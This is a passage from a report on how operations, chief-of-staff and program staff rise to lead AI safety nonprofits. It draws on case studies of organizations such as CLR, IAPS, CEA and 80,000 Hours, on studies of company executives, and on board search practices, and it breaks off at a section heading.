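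Legislators and funders can see whether a bill passed, but it is much harder to tell how much one campaigner contributed. Lobbying is also a borderline case of program work. Still, Gandhi had a list of results that people outside his organization knew about, which a chief of staff usually lacks.

The weakness of this route is that someone can run an excellent fellowship for five years without having to compare it with anything else. Program managers tend to argue for their own program, but as chief executive they may have to cut it. They may also never have negotiated a lease, dealt with an employment dispute or presented a whole organization's budget to a board.

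### Tristan Cook at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on "s-risks", risks of suffering on an enormous scale, particularly from conflict involving powerful AI systems. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025 because he had come to think that people are "clueless" about whether such work reduces or increases expected suffering overall.

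Clifton (2025) wrote that the other researchers on CLR's Conceptual Research team had reached a similar view, but that the rest of the staff and the board had not. The team, which worked on CLR's most theoretical questions, now doubted the case for the organization's mission. This probably shaped the succession, in which leadership passed to the heads of the other two teams. Tristan Cook, head of Community & Engagement, became managing director, and Mia Taylor, head of Empirical Research, became interim research director.

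Cook had led his team for only a few months. Clifton praised him for redesigning CLR's introductory fellowships and getting them running, and described both successors as sharp, conscientious and dedicated. Both had entered CLR through its summer research fellowship, Cook in 2021 and Taylor in 2022.

He is a mixed case, and may even count as a researcher-leader. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* says he researched s-risk strategy before he led community building. If he spent most of his time between 2021 and 2025 on research, his few months running a program show more about how he got the job than about his training. His research background must have helped, since the new leaders first had to decide on CLR's direction after its own researchers had questioned the old one.

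The arrangement with two leaders ended in August 2025, when Taylor left. She had planned to spend four months considering other options before making a longer commitment. Cook stayed as managing director, and Niels Warncke took over empirical research. Abraham Rowe, a former COO of the research organization Rethink Priorities, served as CLR's part-time COO throughout 2025.

By the end of that year CLR had narrowed its research. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported that its empirical work now focused on how language models come to adopt malicious personas, and its conceptual work on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that are meant to leave no party worse off. Cook was in charge during this change, but Taylor and then Warncke led the empirical work, so the new agenda can't be attributed to him.

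Cook's old department, community building, shrank while he led CLR. CLR kept its essential functions going but gave its broader activities lower priority because staff left in 2024 and 2025. It planned to hire a community coordinator in 2026. By November of that year, it had a research community manager, and Cook was still managing director.

Clifton also helped with the handover, and moved part-time to Polaris Ventures, a grantmaker, to lead its animal welfare grants. In November 2026 both he and Taylor were on CLR's board of trustees, so Cook answers to a board that includes his predecessor and a former peer. They know the job well, but Cook may find it awkward to reverse something they did.

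### Jenny Marron at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Jenny Marron already had outside relationships when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, hired her as director of policy and engagement in October 2024. She had served at the White House National Security Council and held several posts at the State Department between 2010 and 2019, where she led teams working on violence mitigation and conflict stabilization. Her role at IAPS was to help it connect research with government policy.

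She became executive director in the second half of 2025, after about a year. In its announcement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy credited her with strengthening its partnerships and expanding its policy reach. This is a good record for an organization that needs officials to read its work, though such achievements are hard to measure.

IAPS reorganized the posts around her at the same time. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder and its chief advisory executive, became chief strategy officer and would continue to guide the institute's long-term vision and research priorities. Zoe Williams became managing director, which meant running daily operations at IAPS, though it was the top job at CLR. Renan Araujo, as director of programs, took responsibility for fellowships and events.

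Marron could therefore take the top job without having run payroll or an AI research program. The division of authority between her and Wildeford is less clear. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Jennifer Marron*, she sets the institute's strategic direction, which overlaps with what Wildeford was to guide. The two may agree on most things, or one may decide in practice. Marron was still executive director in 2026, when the institute hired a new policy director.

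She counts as an operations-origin leader because her work at IAPS before the promotion was mostly outreach, but that label is based on about a year in the field, and she had spent longer in government. Some employers in the field would accept less management experience to get more field knowledge. IAPS instead chose someone who had managed teams for years but was fairly new to AI nonprofits, and it kept a founder involved in research strategy.

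### Interim posts and moves back down

Program staff also become chief executives temporarily. Constellation runs a research center in Berkeley and fellowships for people entering AI safety. Nicole Ross led its Convening team, which works on collaboration across the field, before she became interim chief executive. Constellation listed her as interim in both February and November 2026, so she has held the post for at least nine months. The director of Convening was also interim, which would make it easy for Ross to return to her old job.

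Ross had also worked at CEA, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and she sat on the three-person board of EV US when it appointed Robinson. A program manager who has served on a board already knows what board members worry about and what they want to hear from a chief executive.

Rob Gledhill made a similar move in 2023, when he went from head of groups at CEA to chief executive of EV UK. The change was smaller than it looks, because CEA was one of Effective Ventures' projects. In Effective Ventures' *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK*, Lempel, whom he replaced, emphasized Gledhill's eight years as a consultant and six years as a manager, as well as his time leading a team at CEA. The job mostly involved the charity's legal and financial affairs, so knowing how to support local groups would have been of limited use.

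A chief executive can also return to program work. Olivia Benoit directed the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge and then became executive director of Meridian, also in Cambridge. She is now a senior program manager at Constellation, where she helps founders start AI safety organizations. Her title is less senior, though she may have no less influence, and she is one of the few program managers who can tell new founders from experience what the top job is like.

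### The three routes compared

The table describes typical cases. Robinson managed teams as a chief of staff and Marron arrived with her own contacts, so neither fits the table completely.

| | Operations | Chief of staff | Program staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person learns | How every team works; money, hiring and legal risk | How the leader weighs decisions across the organization | How to design a program, recruit for it and deal with outsiders |
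| What they usually never practice | Representing the organization in public; choosing its main programs | Making an unpopular decision in their own name; running a department | Choosing between programs; managing the whole budget |
| Who vouches for them | The chief executive and colleagues on most teams | Mainly the leader they work for | Participants, partners and funders, as well as their manager |
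| What happens if the sponsor leaves | They are often still needed, because the systems depend on them | They may be promoted, or the next leader may want someone else | Their reputation survives, but the next leader may close the program |

A chief of staff's prospects depend heavily on how the chief executive who backs them leaves. Todd stepped down voluntarily, stayed on as President and had Lempel ready to take over. A chief executive who quarrels with the board and resigns overnight can do little to help their chief of staff, whom the board may associate with decisions it disliked. The next chief executive may also prefer to choose their own chief of staff, because the job requires so much trust.

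A chief of staff can reduce this risk by taking responsibility for work that other people can judge. At Open Philanthropy, the staff on Robinson's communications and grantmaking teams could say what he was like as a manager. At EV US, the board watched him work for most of a year before CEA hired him.

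## Which skills carry over to the top job

People who become chief executives after operations, chief-of-staff or program work usually already know how to run an organization day to day. They have had less practice deciding what it should work on, and many have never had to judge research.

A chief executive sets strategy, hires and manages senior people, raises money, represents the organization, judges research and answers to a board. Individual jobs vary a lot, but typical preparation for each part looks like this:

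| Part of the job | Operations | Chief of staff | Program staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting strategy | Work out what a plan costs and what could go wrong, but seldom choose the plan | Draft strategy and hear the arguments, but someone else decides | Set the strategy for one program |
| Hiring and managing senior people | Run hiring rounds and manage operations staff, but seldom researchers | See how the leader handles difficult staff, but may manage nobody | Select participants; manage junior staff or contractors |
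| Raising money | Prepare budgets and grant reports | Draft proposals and prepare the leader for meetings | Ask funders to support one program |
| Representing the organization | Deal with landlords, lawyers and auditors | Write in the leader's name | Deal with participants, speakers and partner organizations |
| Judging research | Know whether a project is late or over budget | Hear experts disagree about it | Choose applicants or speakers, often with experts' help |
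| Answering to a board | Present the accounts | Prepare the board's papers | Supply results when the chief executive asks |

Operations, chief-of-staff and program jobs give people practice at most of the skills that 80,000 Hours says employers want in senior managers. Its August 2026 review lists delegating, executing, building systems, getting staff to support a change, hiring, setting priorities and reasoning analytically. But the list is meant for COOs, chiefs of staff, recruiters and program managers, and it leaves out fundraising, public speaking and dealing with a board, which a chief executive can't avoid.

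### Managing researchers

An operations manager's most useful experience is probably of growth. 80,000 Hours describes a top candidate as someone who led operations while the staff grew from a handful to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. Someone who has done this has probably hired the wrong people at least once and seen a pay system stop working. They also know how many months pass between deciding to fill a post and getting useful work from the new hire.

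Managing researchers is new to most operations managers and chiefs of staff. A manager can soon tell from unpaid invoices that a bookkeeper is struggling, but a chief executive from operations may not be able to tell whether a researcher who has published nothing for eight months is struggling or close to finishing something difficult. Some researchers will also be slow to take direction from someone who used to arrange their travel. 80,000 Hours notes that research often gets more acclaim than operations or strategy work.

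Researchers who become managers have skill gaps too. In 2026, two people who were trying to move into the field from business operations and technology management interviewed staff at AI safety organizations about hiring for operations, organization-building and research management. One participant described operations teams whose staff had no operations background and made decisions the way researchers would, so the organization had to correct their work and train them further. A researcher might, for instance, treat a payroll deadline as flexible because paper deadlines often move. Another participant described researchers who became managers out of duty, though the job didn't suit them, and who learned to lead people from outside courses and AI tools.

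This evidence is thin because it comes from at most seven people, mainly at governance groups and organizations that recruit and train people for the field. The two interviewers approached about 20 organizations, looking for people who led operations or organization-building, and 12 replied. By the time they published, they had done seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response. They also acknowledged that, as outsiders looking for this kind of work themselves, they were inclined to find that the field needed people like them.

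### Funders, the public and the board

Operations staff at a university can learn a good deal about fundraising. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who helped hire and manage operations staff at FHI, told 80,000 Hours that a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year from research councils and trusts. Research councils publish their questions in advance, but a philanthropist can ask in conversation why the organization should exist, or why it deserves the money more than a similar group, and the chief executive has to answer on the spot. Program staff may have had this conversation already, though only about their own program.

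Public speaking is a bigger gap. According to 80,000 Hours' older review, operations staff need to explain things quickly and clearly to colleagues and suppliers, but don't need outreach skills such as giving talks or writing engaging articles. A founder who stays on as president can cover for a chief executive who lacks these skills, if the two agree on who speaks for the organization.

Reporting to a board is also different from reporting to a boss. A COO's boss sees the work every day and can correct mistakes quickly. Board members see much less and learn most of what they know about the organization from the chief executive. A new chief executive therefore has to decide which problems the board needs to hear about, and must sometimes give it bad news about their own decisions. None of the three jobs offers much practice at this, and even a chief of staff who has written the board's papers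 for years may never have had to defend them.

### A budget under a short forecast

The expert who would trade years of management experience for strategic judgment told 80,000 Hours that such judgment matters, for example, in designing a budget under short AI timelines (forecasts that AI will transform the world within a few years).

A hypothetical nonprofit with 30 staff spends $8 million a year, takes in $6 million and has $12 million in reserve, so the reserve will last six years. The chief executive thinks that AI may reach a decisive stage in two years, after which the organization's work will matter much less, and proposes hiring 15 more people now. Spending would rise to $12 million a year, and the reserve would run out after two years. To keep spending within its income, the organization would then have to cut its staff from 45 to about 22.

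An operations manager can work all of this out, and may also see that both plans spend $48 million over six years. The fast plan spends $24 million of it in the first two years and the slow plan $16 million, so the fast plan pays for $8 million more work before the date that worries the chief executive. If nothing decisive happens for six years, the fast plan gains nothing and the organization has to dismiss half its staff. Suppose the dismissals do as much damage as losing $3 million of work. If *p* is the probability of the two-year case, and these are the only two possibilities, the fast plan is better when 8*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 27%.

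Management experience changes this result. Anyone who has hired 15 people at once knows that new hires won't do a full year's work in their first year. If they are half as productive as existing staff that year, the fast plan loses another $2 million of work whether or not the forecast is right. The gain in the two-year case falls to $6 million, the loss in the six-year case rises to $5 million, and *p* now has to be above about 45%.

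To estimate *p*, the chief executive has to know what the forecasts are based on, who disagrees with them and why. Administrative skill doesn't help with that. Field knowledge also helps them notice which other assumptions are wrong. Donors might give much more as AI advances, in which case income would rise above $6 million and the dismissals might never happen. Fifteen junior researchers might also be the wrong people to hire. MATS Research, which runs a training program for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Their organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of that work.

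The forecast also affects what to cut. If the decisive stage is two years away, a fellowship whose graduates need four years to become useful is worth little compared with a team that will publish safety tests this spring.

Trading management experience for field expertise is therefore riskier than it sounds. A candidate with excellent field knowledge but no management experience could correctly put *p* at 35%, but forget that new staff start slowly. The candidate would then think the threshold is 27% and hire 15 people when it would have been better to wait.

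### Weeks or years

People in the field disagree about whether field knowledge or seniority takes longer to acquire. Several participants in the 2026 interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most operations and management jobs. They said that professional judgment and outside relationships take years, sometimes decades. One organization hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to handle its relations with other institutions. That person knew enough within weeks and went on to make the organization much more efficient.

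80,000 Hours is less optimistic about newcomers. Its August 2026 review says that much of the field's knowledge is tacit and takes time to absorb, and that staff are often too busy to teach it. A reader who had once run a small AI safety group objected to the interview study on similar grounds, doubting that weeks were enough without a lot of individual mentoring. The reader also thought it was easy to reduce other people's worldviews to a few bullet points and wrongly believe you understood them.

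Nobody has systematically compared how the two kinds of hire turn out, and both sides may be right about different jobs or organizations. According to 80,000 Hours, MIRI has a detailed worldview that affects all its work, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, has less of a shared position. Weeks may well be enough for someone who handles institutional relations and can ask a colleague about anything unfamiliar, but other people often bring such questions to the chief executive.

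Leaders who rose inside the field are more likely to lack senior experience than field knowledge. Malo Bourgon knew the field well when he took over MIRI, but MIRI was also where he had learned to manage. The 2026 participants complained, without prompting, that the field is young and has too few people who know how businesses or governments work. One had joined a six-year-old organization that kept no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to reconstruct its history by contacting former employees one by one. Another had run informal training on managing people and writing standard procedures, and had met a lot of friction. The participant who had done the most hiring thought the best sign in an operations candidate was experience at other nonprofits, which have similar legal duties and funding cycles.

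### What studies of executives found

Studies of company executives have much larger samples, though the companies are very different from a safety nonprofit. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) used assessments of 316 candidates for CEO at companies with private equity investors. About half the assessments were for buyouts, in which investors take over a more mature business, and the rest were for younger companies with venture capital. A consulting firm interviewed each candidate for four hours about their life and career and graded them on 30 traits, such as persistence and listening skills. The economists then tried to find out how the 224 who got or kept the job had done.

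In the buyouts, CEOs with strong execution skills did better, meaning those who were fast, aggressive, persistent and proactive, with high standards and a strong work ethic. A CEO who scored one standard deviation higher on execution, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to its top sixth, was 13 to 36 percentage points more likely to succeed, depending on how the economists measured success. With the same difference in general ability, a CEO was about 28 points more likely to succeed when investors judged success. Interpersonal skills had no clear effect. These estimates are rough, because the ones based on investors' judgments used only 32 buyout CEOs and the largest sample had 88. Better companies may also have hired a particular type of CEO, although the economists doubted that this explained much.

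A 30-person nonprofit has more in common with the venture-backed companies, which were smaller and less predictable. In those companies, neither execution skills nor general ability was clearly linked to success, and CEOs with better interpersonal skills did somewhat worse. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that luck may have obscured the CEO's influence, or that young companies need specific knowledge more than general management talent. Venture-backed CEOs who scored higher for keeping commitments also did slightly worse. The economists speculate that the head of a small company has too many tasks to get stuck on any one of them. This finding is awkward for operations staff, who often build their reputations on keeping commitments.

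The study gives little support to the idea that a small nonprofit will do better under someone from operations, because researchers can also be fast and persistent, and safety nonprofits have no measure of success comparable to an investor's profit.

Years of management experience had no clear link with success in either group. This is weak evidence against valuing seniority, because most candidates for these jobs were veterans. In a larger sample from the same consulting firm, the average CEO candidate had worked for about 25 years. Fifteen years of management may be as good as 20, but five years are still much better than none.

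*Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2017) analyzed 2,603 assessments, including 817 of CEO candidates and 165 of COO candidates. The CEO candidates had more general ability on average. They also leaned toward execution over interpersonal skills, charisma over analysis, and strategy over managerial detail. CFO candidates leaned the other way on all four dimensions. COO candidates fell in between, except that they were the most focused on detail. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) found the same four dimensions in more than 4,900 assessments.

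About 10% of the people the firm had assessed for other jobs later became CEOs. Those who scored one standard deviation higher for strategic focus were about 17% more likely to do so, which means a chance of about 12% instead of 10%. A preference for detail therefore seems to hold people back only a little. The finding also covers only who gets the job, not who does it well. In a nonprofit of 30 people, where the COO may already share in strategy and fundraising, it is a reason to check whether a particular COO can leave details to others, but not to rule COOs out.

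CEO candidates were about 18% more likely to get the job for each standard deviation they leaned toward interpersonal skills. Kaplan and Sorensen suspect that boards give these skills too much weight, because success in the buyouts had depended on execution.

A strong record in one job can also be a poor guide to performance in the next. Benson, Li and Shue's *Promotions and the Peter Principle* tests the half-joking principle that people rise until they reach a job they do badly. It covers sales workers at 131 firms, about 40,000 people according to Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle Tested* (2019). According to the economists' summary on Naked Capitalism, *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among workers who became managers, those with twice the earlier sales added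 7.5% less to their subordinates' sales. The firms may have had a good reason to promote this way, because the prospect of promotion makes everyone sell harder.

The evidence about sales managers applies best to a nonprofit that puts its most productive researcher in charge of the other researchers. A COO already manages people, so becoming chief executive is a different kind of change. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe's short time as chief executive of CEA may still be an example of the same problem. But a sales manager's job is very different from a chief executive's, and nonprofits can't rank their operations staff by revenue.

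### Judging research without research training

A chief executive needs no scientific training to check whether a research team finished what it planned, or whether other organizations use its results. Checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion takes an expert, but the expert can be someone else. Judging whether the work was worth doing is much harder.

MATS Research calls this ability "research taste", meaning the ability to spot promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. The people it interviewed considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill in technical work and the hardest to develop. They also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether a researcher is independent or does well only under close supervision. If mentors can't always tell after working with someone for that long,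 a chief executive who reads a monthly update is unlikely to be able to tell alone.

People disagree about how much research training a manager needs. 80,000 Hours now says that research managers need some knowledge of the work they oversee, but less than the researchers have. In an older review, it said that research management often requires graduate study. In the 2026 interviews, one participant thought that a strong project manager with no background close to research would struggle, and another thought that seniority mattered more.

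Research training has limits too. Someone who spent six years studying the inner workings of neural networks may know little about AI policy and may overrate the kind of research they used to do. A chief executive from operations has no old research agenda to defend. This helps when two teams want the same money, but only a little if the chief executive can't follow what either team is saying.

The usual remedy is to appoint a research director and leave most of these judgments to them. This doesn't work when the question is about the research director, such as whether to renew their contract or move a third of their budget to policy work. The chief executive can then turn to outside reviewers. One sensible approach is to pay three researchers from other organizations to spend a day each reading the research plan, and to ask each separately what they would cut. This costs little, but the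 field is small, so reviewers may be friends of the team or compete with it for grants. They also aren't much of a check if the research director chose them.

A chief executive without research training can also rely on references to judge candidates. In the MATS Research interviews, an endorsement from a trusted colleague who had worked with a candidate carried more weight than credentials or publications. But the chief executive has to know the field well enough to tell whose word to trust.

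Sometimes the research director and the reviewers will disagree, and the chief executive still has to choose. It helps if the chief executive asked all of them, before the project began, to predict in writing what it would show and by when. After a few years of these predictions, even a chief executive who can't follow the mathematics will have some idea whose to trust, though an organization that expects AI to reach a decisive stage within two years may not have that long.

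## How boards choose, and how often they choose operations staff

A board can give the top job to someone it already knows, appoint an interim chief executive and watch how they do, or run a search. People from operations, chief-of-staff and program posts have become chief executive in all three ways, though some only temporarily. What the board knows about them beforehand varies a lot.

### Direct appointment

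Malo Bourgon at MIRI (after a trial), Tara Mac Aulay at CEA and Howie Lempel at 80,000 Hours got the top job without any publicly reported competitor. A board that considers only one internal candidate can find out whether their budgets were accurate, whether staff trust them and what they did the last time something went badly wrong. But it doesn't find out who else was available, and its main adviser is often the departing leader, who may be in a hurry to leave.

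METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, promoted a chief of staff, Emma Abele, in the same way. According to METR's *Emma Abele*, she joined in March 2023, gradually took over more of growing and managing the team, and worked with the founder, Beth Barnes, on the main decisions. She became executive director and has been on leave since February 2025, but she still advises METR and sits on its board.

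A planned succession gives the board more time. BERI expects its next deputy director to be able to run the organization alone within one to two years. The deputy will report to the board every quarter, so members can form their own opinion of the deputy long before they have to decide.

BERI wants a deputy to start with financial intuition, clear writing, independent judgment and at least four years of operations or management experience. The deputy can learn about AI safety research and the organizations around it later. Some other employers in the field have the opposite priorities, but BERI's preference makes sense because its main work is administration.

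Elizabeth Cooper, who now runs BERI, tracked her hours when she was its deputy director. Over 12 months, according to her account for BERI, she spent 35% of her time helping university research groups with things like hiring and payments. Another 23% went to general management, including almost daily meetings with the executive director, and 15% to finance. Fundraising, HR, travel and special projects together took 14%. Even a deputy who expects to take over may therefore get little fundraising practice.

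### Interim terms

Appointing an interim chief executive lets the board see how someone handles the actual job. If it goes badly, the interim leader can return to their old post, so the board doesn't have to dismiss anyone. But the board may learn less than it hoped if the interim leader is brought in to handle a crisis, as at Effective Ventures. They can show that they stay calm and keep the organization solvent, but they may never get to choose a new strategy.

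Brenton Mayer became interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours in December 2022, while Lempel was on leave at EV UK, and held the post for about 13 months. He had been a doctor before joining in 2017, and became director of internal systems, a job that covers operations, legal compliance, hiring and the office, with a team of about five. When Lempel decided not to come back, 80,000 Hours advertised for a permanent chief executive and said it would more likely than not choose an internal candidate.

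It did. In January 2024 a five-person committee picked Niel Bowerman, the boards of Effective Ventures approved the choice, and Mayer became COO.

Bowerman began as a climate physicist and activist. He co-founded CEA and was assistant director of FHI before he joined 80,000 Hours, where he became director of special projects. That job is close to a chief of staff's and consists of leading temporary projects for the chief executive, usually in strategy or operations, such as fundraising, the annual review or a salary update. Bowerman had helped oversee the growth of the job board, which by then featured about 400 jobs a month, and had led 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022. He had also written an article about working in US AI policy.

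According to 80,000 Hours, the committee chose him because it thought his drive and attitude would help him improve the organization and shift its strategy to keep up with events. It was particularly impressed by how he used evidence in difficult strategic decisions and by the clarity of his vision. It also liked his habit of starting valuable projects and delegating them, his knowledge of the different programs, and his frankness about his weaknesses.

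The committee scored the top candidates on eight criteria: judgment, ability to inspire, social skills, using people well, drive, resilience, commitment to the mission and understanding of the organization. The criteria did not include research ability or financial skill. The scores drew partly on staff surveys, which may help an internal candidate from operations, because people on every team have dealt with that person.

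The committee considered three internal candidates but identified only Bowerman, and it didn't say whether Mayer wanted the permanent job, so Mayer's case doesn't show a board rejecting an operations candidate. Bowerman's previous post was also partly operations. Everyone who has run 80,000 Hours since Benjamin Todd stepped down came from a post as chief of staff, director of internal systems or director of special projects. By November 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Mayer had Bowerman's old job.

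Researchers serve interim terms too. A biography of Ben Garfinkel from CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes him as acting director of GovAI, and by June 2026 he was its executive director. There are too few cases to show whether an interim term helps researchers more than it helps operations staff.

### The search at the Centre for Effective Altruism

CEA's 2023 search is useful because the committee that ran it, Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson, published so much about it. The committee received over 400 nominations, approached more than 150 people and spoke to about 60. Over 25 people applied, and around 20 of them began drafting a strategy for CEA. The committee gathered references for about 15 people and then concentrated on fewer than five.

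Anyone could nominate a candidate, including themselves, but CEA didn't invite general applications. Professional recruiters had advised the committee that a narrower, more personal approach would appeal to the strongest candidates, many of whom weren't looking for a job. The committee had expected some of its eventual favorites to say no.

This made the initial choice of whom to approach very important. By the committee's rough estimate, about 15% of the people it approached had led an organization at least as large as CEA, 30% had led a small one or done something comparable, and 35% had other senior management experience. Fewer than 5% had little or no obvious management experience. A COO would have fitted in easily, but the committee probably wouldn't have approached someone who had run payroll and offices for five years without managing anybody.

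Knowledge of effective altruism mattered less than one might expect. About half the people approached had a lot of it, 40% had some and 10% had very little. At the start, Zabel and colleagues had said that candidates needn't have worked in effective altruism or be uncritical fans of it, but should have a compelling strategy, management experience, good judgment and integrity. They were also enthusiastic about candidates who would change CEA a lot, for instance by closing programs or renaming it. A board that simply promotes its COO is less likely to get such proposals.

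One reader asked why the committee had no experienced executive recruiter, and suspected that effective altruists were again trusting familiarity over expertise. An adviser to the committee answered that outside firms had often been unhelpful or even harmful in decisions that needed a lot of context. HR consultants, for example, tended to assume that an organization and its staff were adversaries. The committee had an adviser with corporate experience of hiring and managing hundreds of people. A committee of insiders can help an operations candidate if its members know that the candidate rescued the organization's finances, but it can hurt if they mainly remember the candidate booking meeting rooms.

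In December 2023, about eight months after asking the public to suggest candidates, CEA announced that it had chosen Zachary Robinson, a former chief of staff. Many of the people involved already knew him. In a comment on the announcement from Effective Ventures, a committee member wrote that Robinson had been among the five to ten most promising candidates from the beginning, and that the committee had probably spent too long on the search.

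The committee member still thought much of the effort was worthwhile. The committee hadn't known of some of the other top candidates when it started, so the search could easily have ended differently. A thorough process also gave the staff and the board more confidence in the new chief executive. Robinson also had commitments at Effective Ventures that might have delayed him until February anyway. These are decent reasons for an organization of CEA's size, but a nonprofit with ten staff could hardly spare the people for 60 conversations.

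### What blinded work tests can and cannot reveal

The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that its search included dozens of blinded work tests, in which graders don't know who wrote each answer. Blinding can protect candidates with operations backgrounds, because a grader who thinks of operations staff as bookkeepers can't mark down a good strategy for that reason.

Blinding also hides a candidate's record, which may be their strongest qualification. An anonymous strategy paper doesn't show that a candidate once took an organization from 10 staff to 40 without missing a payday. The Zabel committee paid more attention to the papers' reasoning and communication than to whether it agreed with the plans. That is fair to people who know little about CEA, but it may favor candidates who have spent years writing arguments, as many researchers have.

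A board could instead test for operations experience by giving each candidate the accounts of a 20-person nonprofit, the news that a $600,000 grant has fallen through, and half a day to write a plan for the next three months. Someone who has managed budgets will probably ask which remaining grants are restricted to particular projects and how much notice the organization must give staff before dismissing them, while someone who hasn't may cut every team by 10%. But a good plan doesn't show whether its author could tell four colleagues that they are losing their jobs, or whether the other 16 would want to stay.

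CEA's committee had tried out one early task on people with much less experience than the candidates, and the task was less informative than the committee had hoped. Only a small number of candidates did a management task or a structured interview.

References fill some of the gap. Max Dalton, one of the three committee members, found the calls very informative and was glad to have made them early rather than at the end, as most recruiters do. A former boss can describe how a candidate handled a budget crisis or a difficult employee. But nobody can anonymize a reference call, and having worked for someone the committee trusts helps a candidate.

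None of this settles how to compare a COO with a program director or a professor. Zabel and colleagues found it hard to assess people whose management experience and involvement in effective altruism differed so much, and weren't confident they had done it well.

### How common operations-origin leaders are

Nobody seems to know how boards of AI safety nonprofits choose chief executives, or how often they choose operations staff. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed the posts and documents about hiring in the field that she could find from roughly the previous three years. An explanation of how non-researchers become leaders of nonprofits is among the things she thinks somebody should publish. She believes a significant share of current leaders are or used to be researchers, but she keeps no statistics on this. She had been around AI safety for only four months, and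 much of her material came from a few people and organizations that publish a lot.

Her explanation is plausible, though. The field trains far more researchers than generalists. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, while few programs prepare people for operations or for running fellowships and courses. New founders usually need credibility to get funding or a place in an incubator (a program that helps people start organizations), and they usually earn it through research. When an organization can't find a leader, a researcher may also take the job out of duty, which hides the shortage.

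The table applies the rule from the first section to 14 organizations. Several cases, including Bourgon's, were easy to classify. Barnes worked on scaling laws at DeepMind and on alignment at OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Garfinkel has done research on AI and international security, according to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*. Ryan Kidd of MATS did independent alignment research after a physics PhD.

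Other leaders were harder to classify. Jaime Sevilla is executive director of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*. He counts as a researcher-leader mainly because CSER lists him as a research affiliate, which is thin evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists Anthony Aguirre as president and CEO. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* describes him as a physics professor with more than 25 years in cosmology and related work. Cosmology is outside the field, so he doesn't count as a researcher-leader under the rule. Bowerman's label would change if he had spent most of his earlier years on policy research.

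| Organization | Chief executive | As of | Main earlier work in the field | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Niel Bowerman | Nov 2026 | Special projects; assistant director of FHI | Operations-origin, probably |
| BERI | Elizabeth Cooper | Apr 2026 | Deputy director | Operations-origin |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Zachary Robinson | Nov 2026 | Chief of staff | Operations-origin |
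| Constellation | Nicole Ross (interim) | Nov 2026 | Program leadership | Operations-origin |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Brigit Goebelbecker | Sep 2026 (appointed) | Strategy and organization-building | Operations-origin |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Jenny Marron | 2026 | Policy engagement | Operations-origin |
| MIRI | Malo Bourgon | Aug 2026 | Program management; COO | Operations-origin |
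| Center on Long-Term Risk | Tristan Cook | Nov 2026 | Research; community programs | Mixed |
| Encode | Sunny Gandhi (shared post) | Early 2026 | Policy campaigns | Borderline |
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla | Apr 2026 | Research | Researcher-leader, probably |
| GovAI | Ben Garfinkel | Jun 2026 | Research | Researcher-leader |
| MATS | Ryan Kidd | Nov 2026 | Research | Researcher-leader |
| METR | Beth Barnes | Feb 2026 | Research | Researcher-leader |
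| Future of Life Institute | Anthony Aguirre | Feb 2025 | Unclear; physics research outside the field | Unclear |

Seven of the 14 leaders in the table are operations-origin, but the table is too selective to estimate their share of the field's chief executives. The first nine organizations were included because their leaders came at least partly from operations, chief-of-staff or program work. The other five were included because they are well known, and none has a leader who clearly came from operations. Adding ten research groups run by scientists would reduce the share from 50% to 29%. The table also leaves out closed organizations and most very small ones.

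Counting leaders on a single date can also mislead. METR counts as researcher-led, although Abele, a former chief of staff, was once its executive director. MATS counts as researcher-led because of Kidd's earlier work, though he now runs a large training program and probably spends his days much as a program director would.

Most of the leaders in the table who came from operations run organizations that, like BERI, provide staff, money, space or administration for other people's work. The two exceptions are MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. At both, a former leader or co-founder kept a role in strategy after the new chief executive took over. This pattern may be real, but it could also be chance, given how few organizations there are and how they were chosen.

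Researchers also become chief executives by founding organizations. Barnes founded METR and Kidd co-founded MATS, so neither had to persuade an existing board to pick them over a COO. All seven leaders who came from operations took over organizations that other people had started. If most founders are researchers, as Zurek's account suggests, most chief executives could be researchers even if boards slightly preferred operations staff. Measuring what boards prefer would therefore require counting only appointments made after the founder leaves and recording who else was in the running, and nobody has published such a count.

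Companies offer only a rough comparison. Kaplan and Sorensen found a 10% chance of later becoming a CEO among candidates for COO, CFO and other senior posts. Most of these candidates were already in upper management, so the figure isn't a promotion rate for operations staff. It also measures a person's chance of becoming a CEO, whereas the table shows where some chief executives came from. Calculating the same chance for AI safety would require knowing how many people work in operations, and Zurek lists reliable estimates of the field's workforce, including operations staff, among the missing data.

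## How research-trained founders hand over management

A researcher who founds a nonprofit also has to manage it. With five staff this takes a few hours a week, but with 30 it can take most of the week, and the founder must either hand over some of the management or nearly stop doing research. Founders usually stay on in some role after handing over, so the new manager works beside someone staff and funders still think of as the leader.

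### Why founders hand over and why they hesitate

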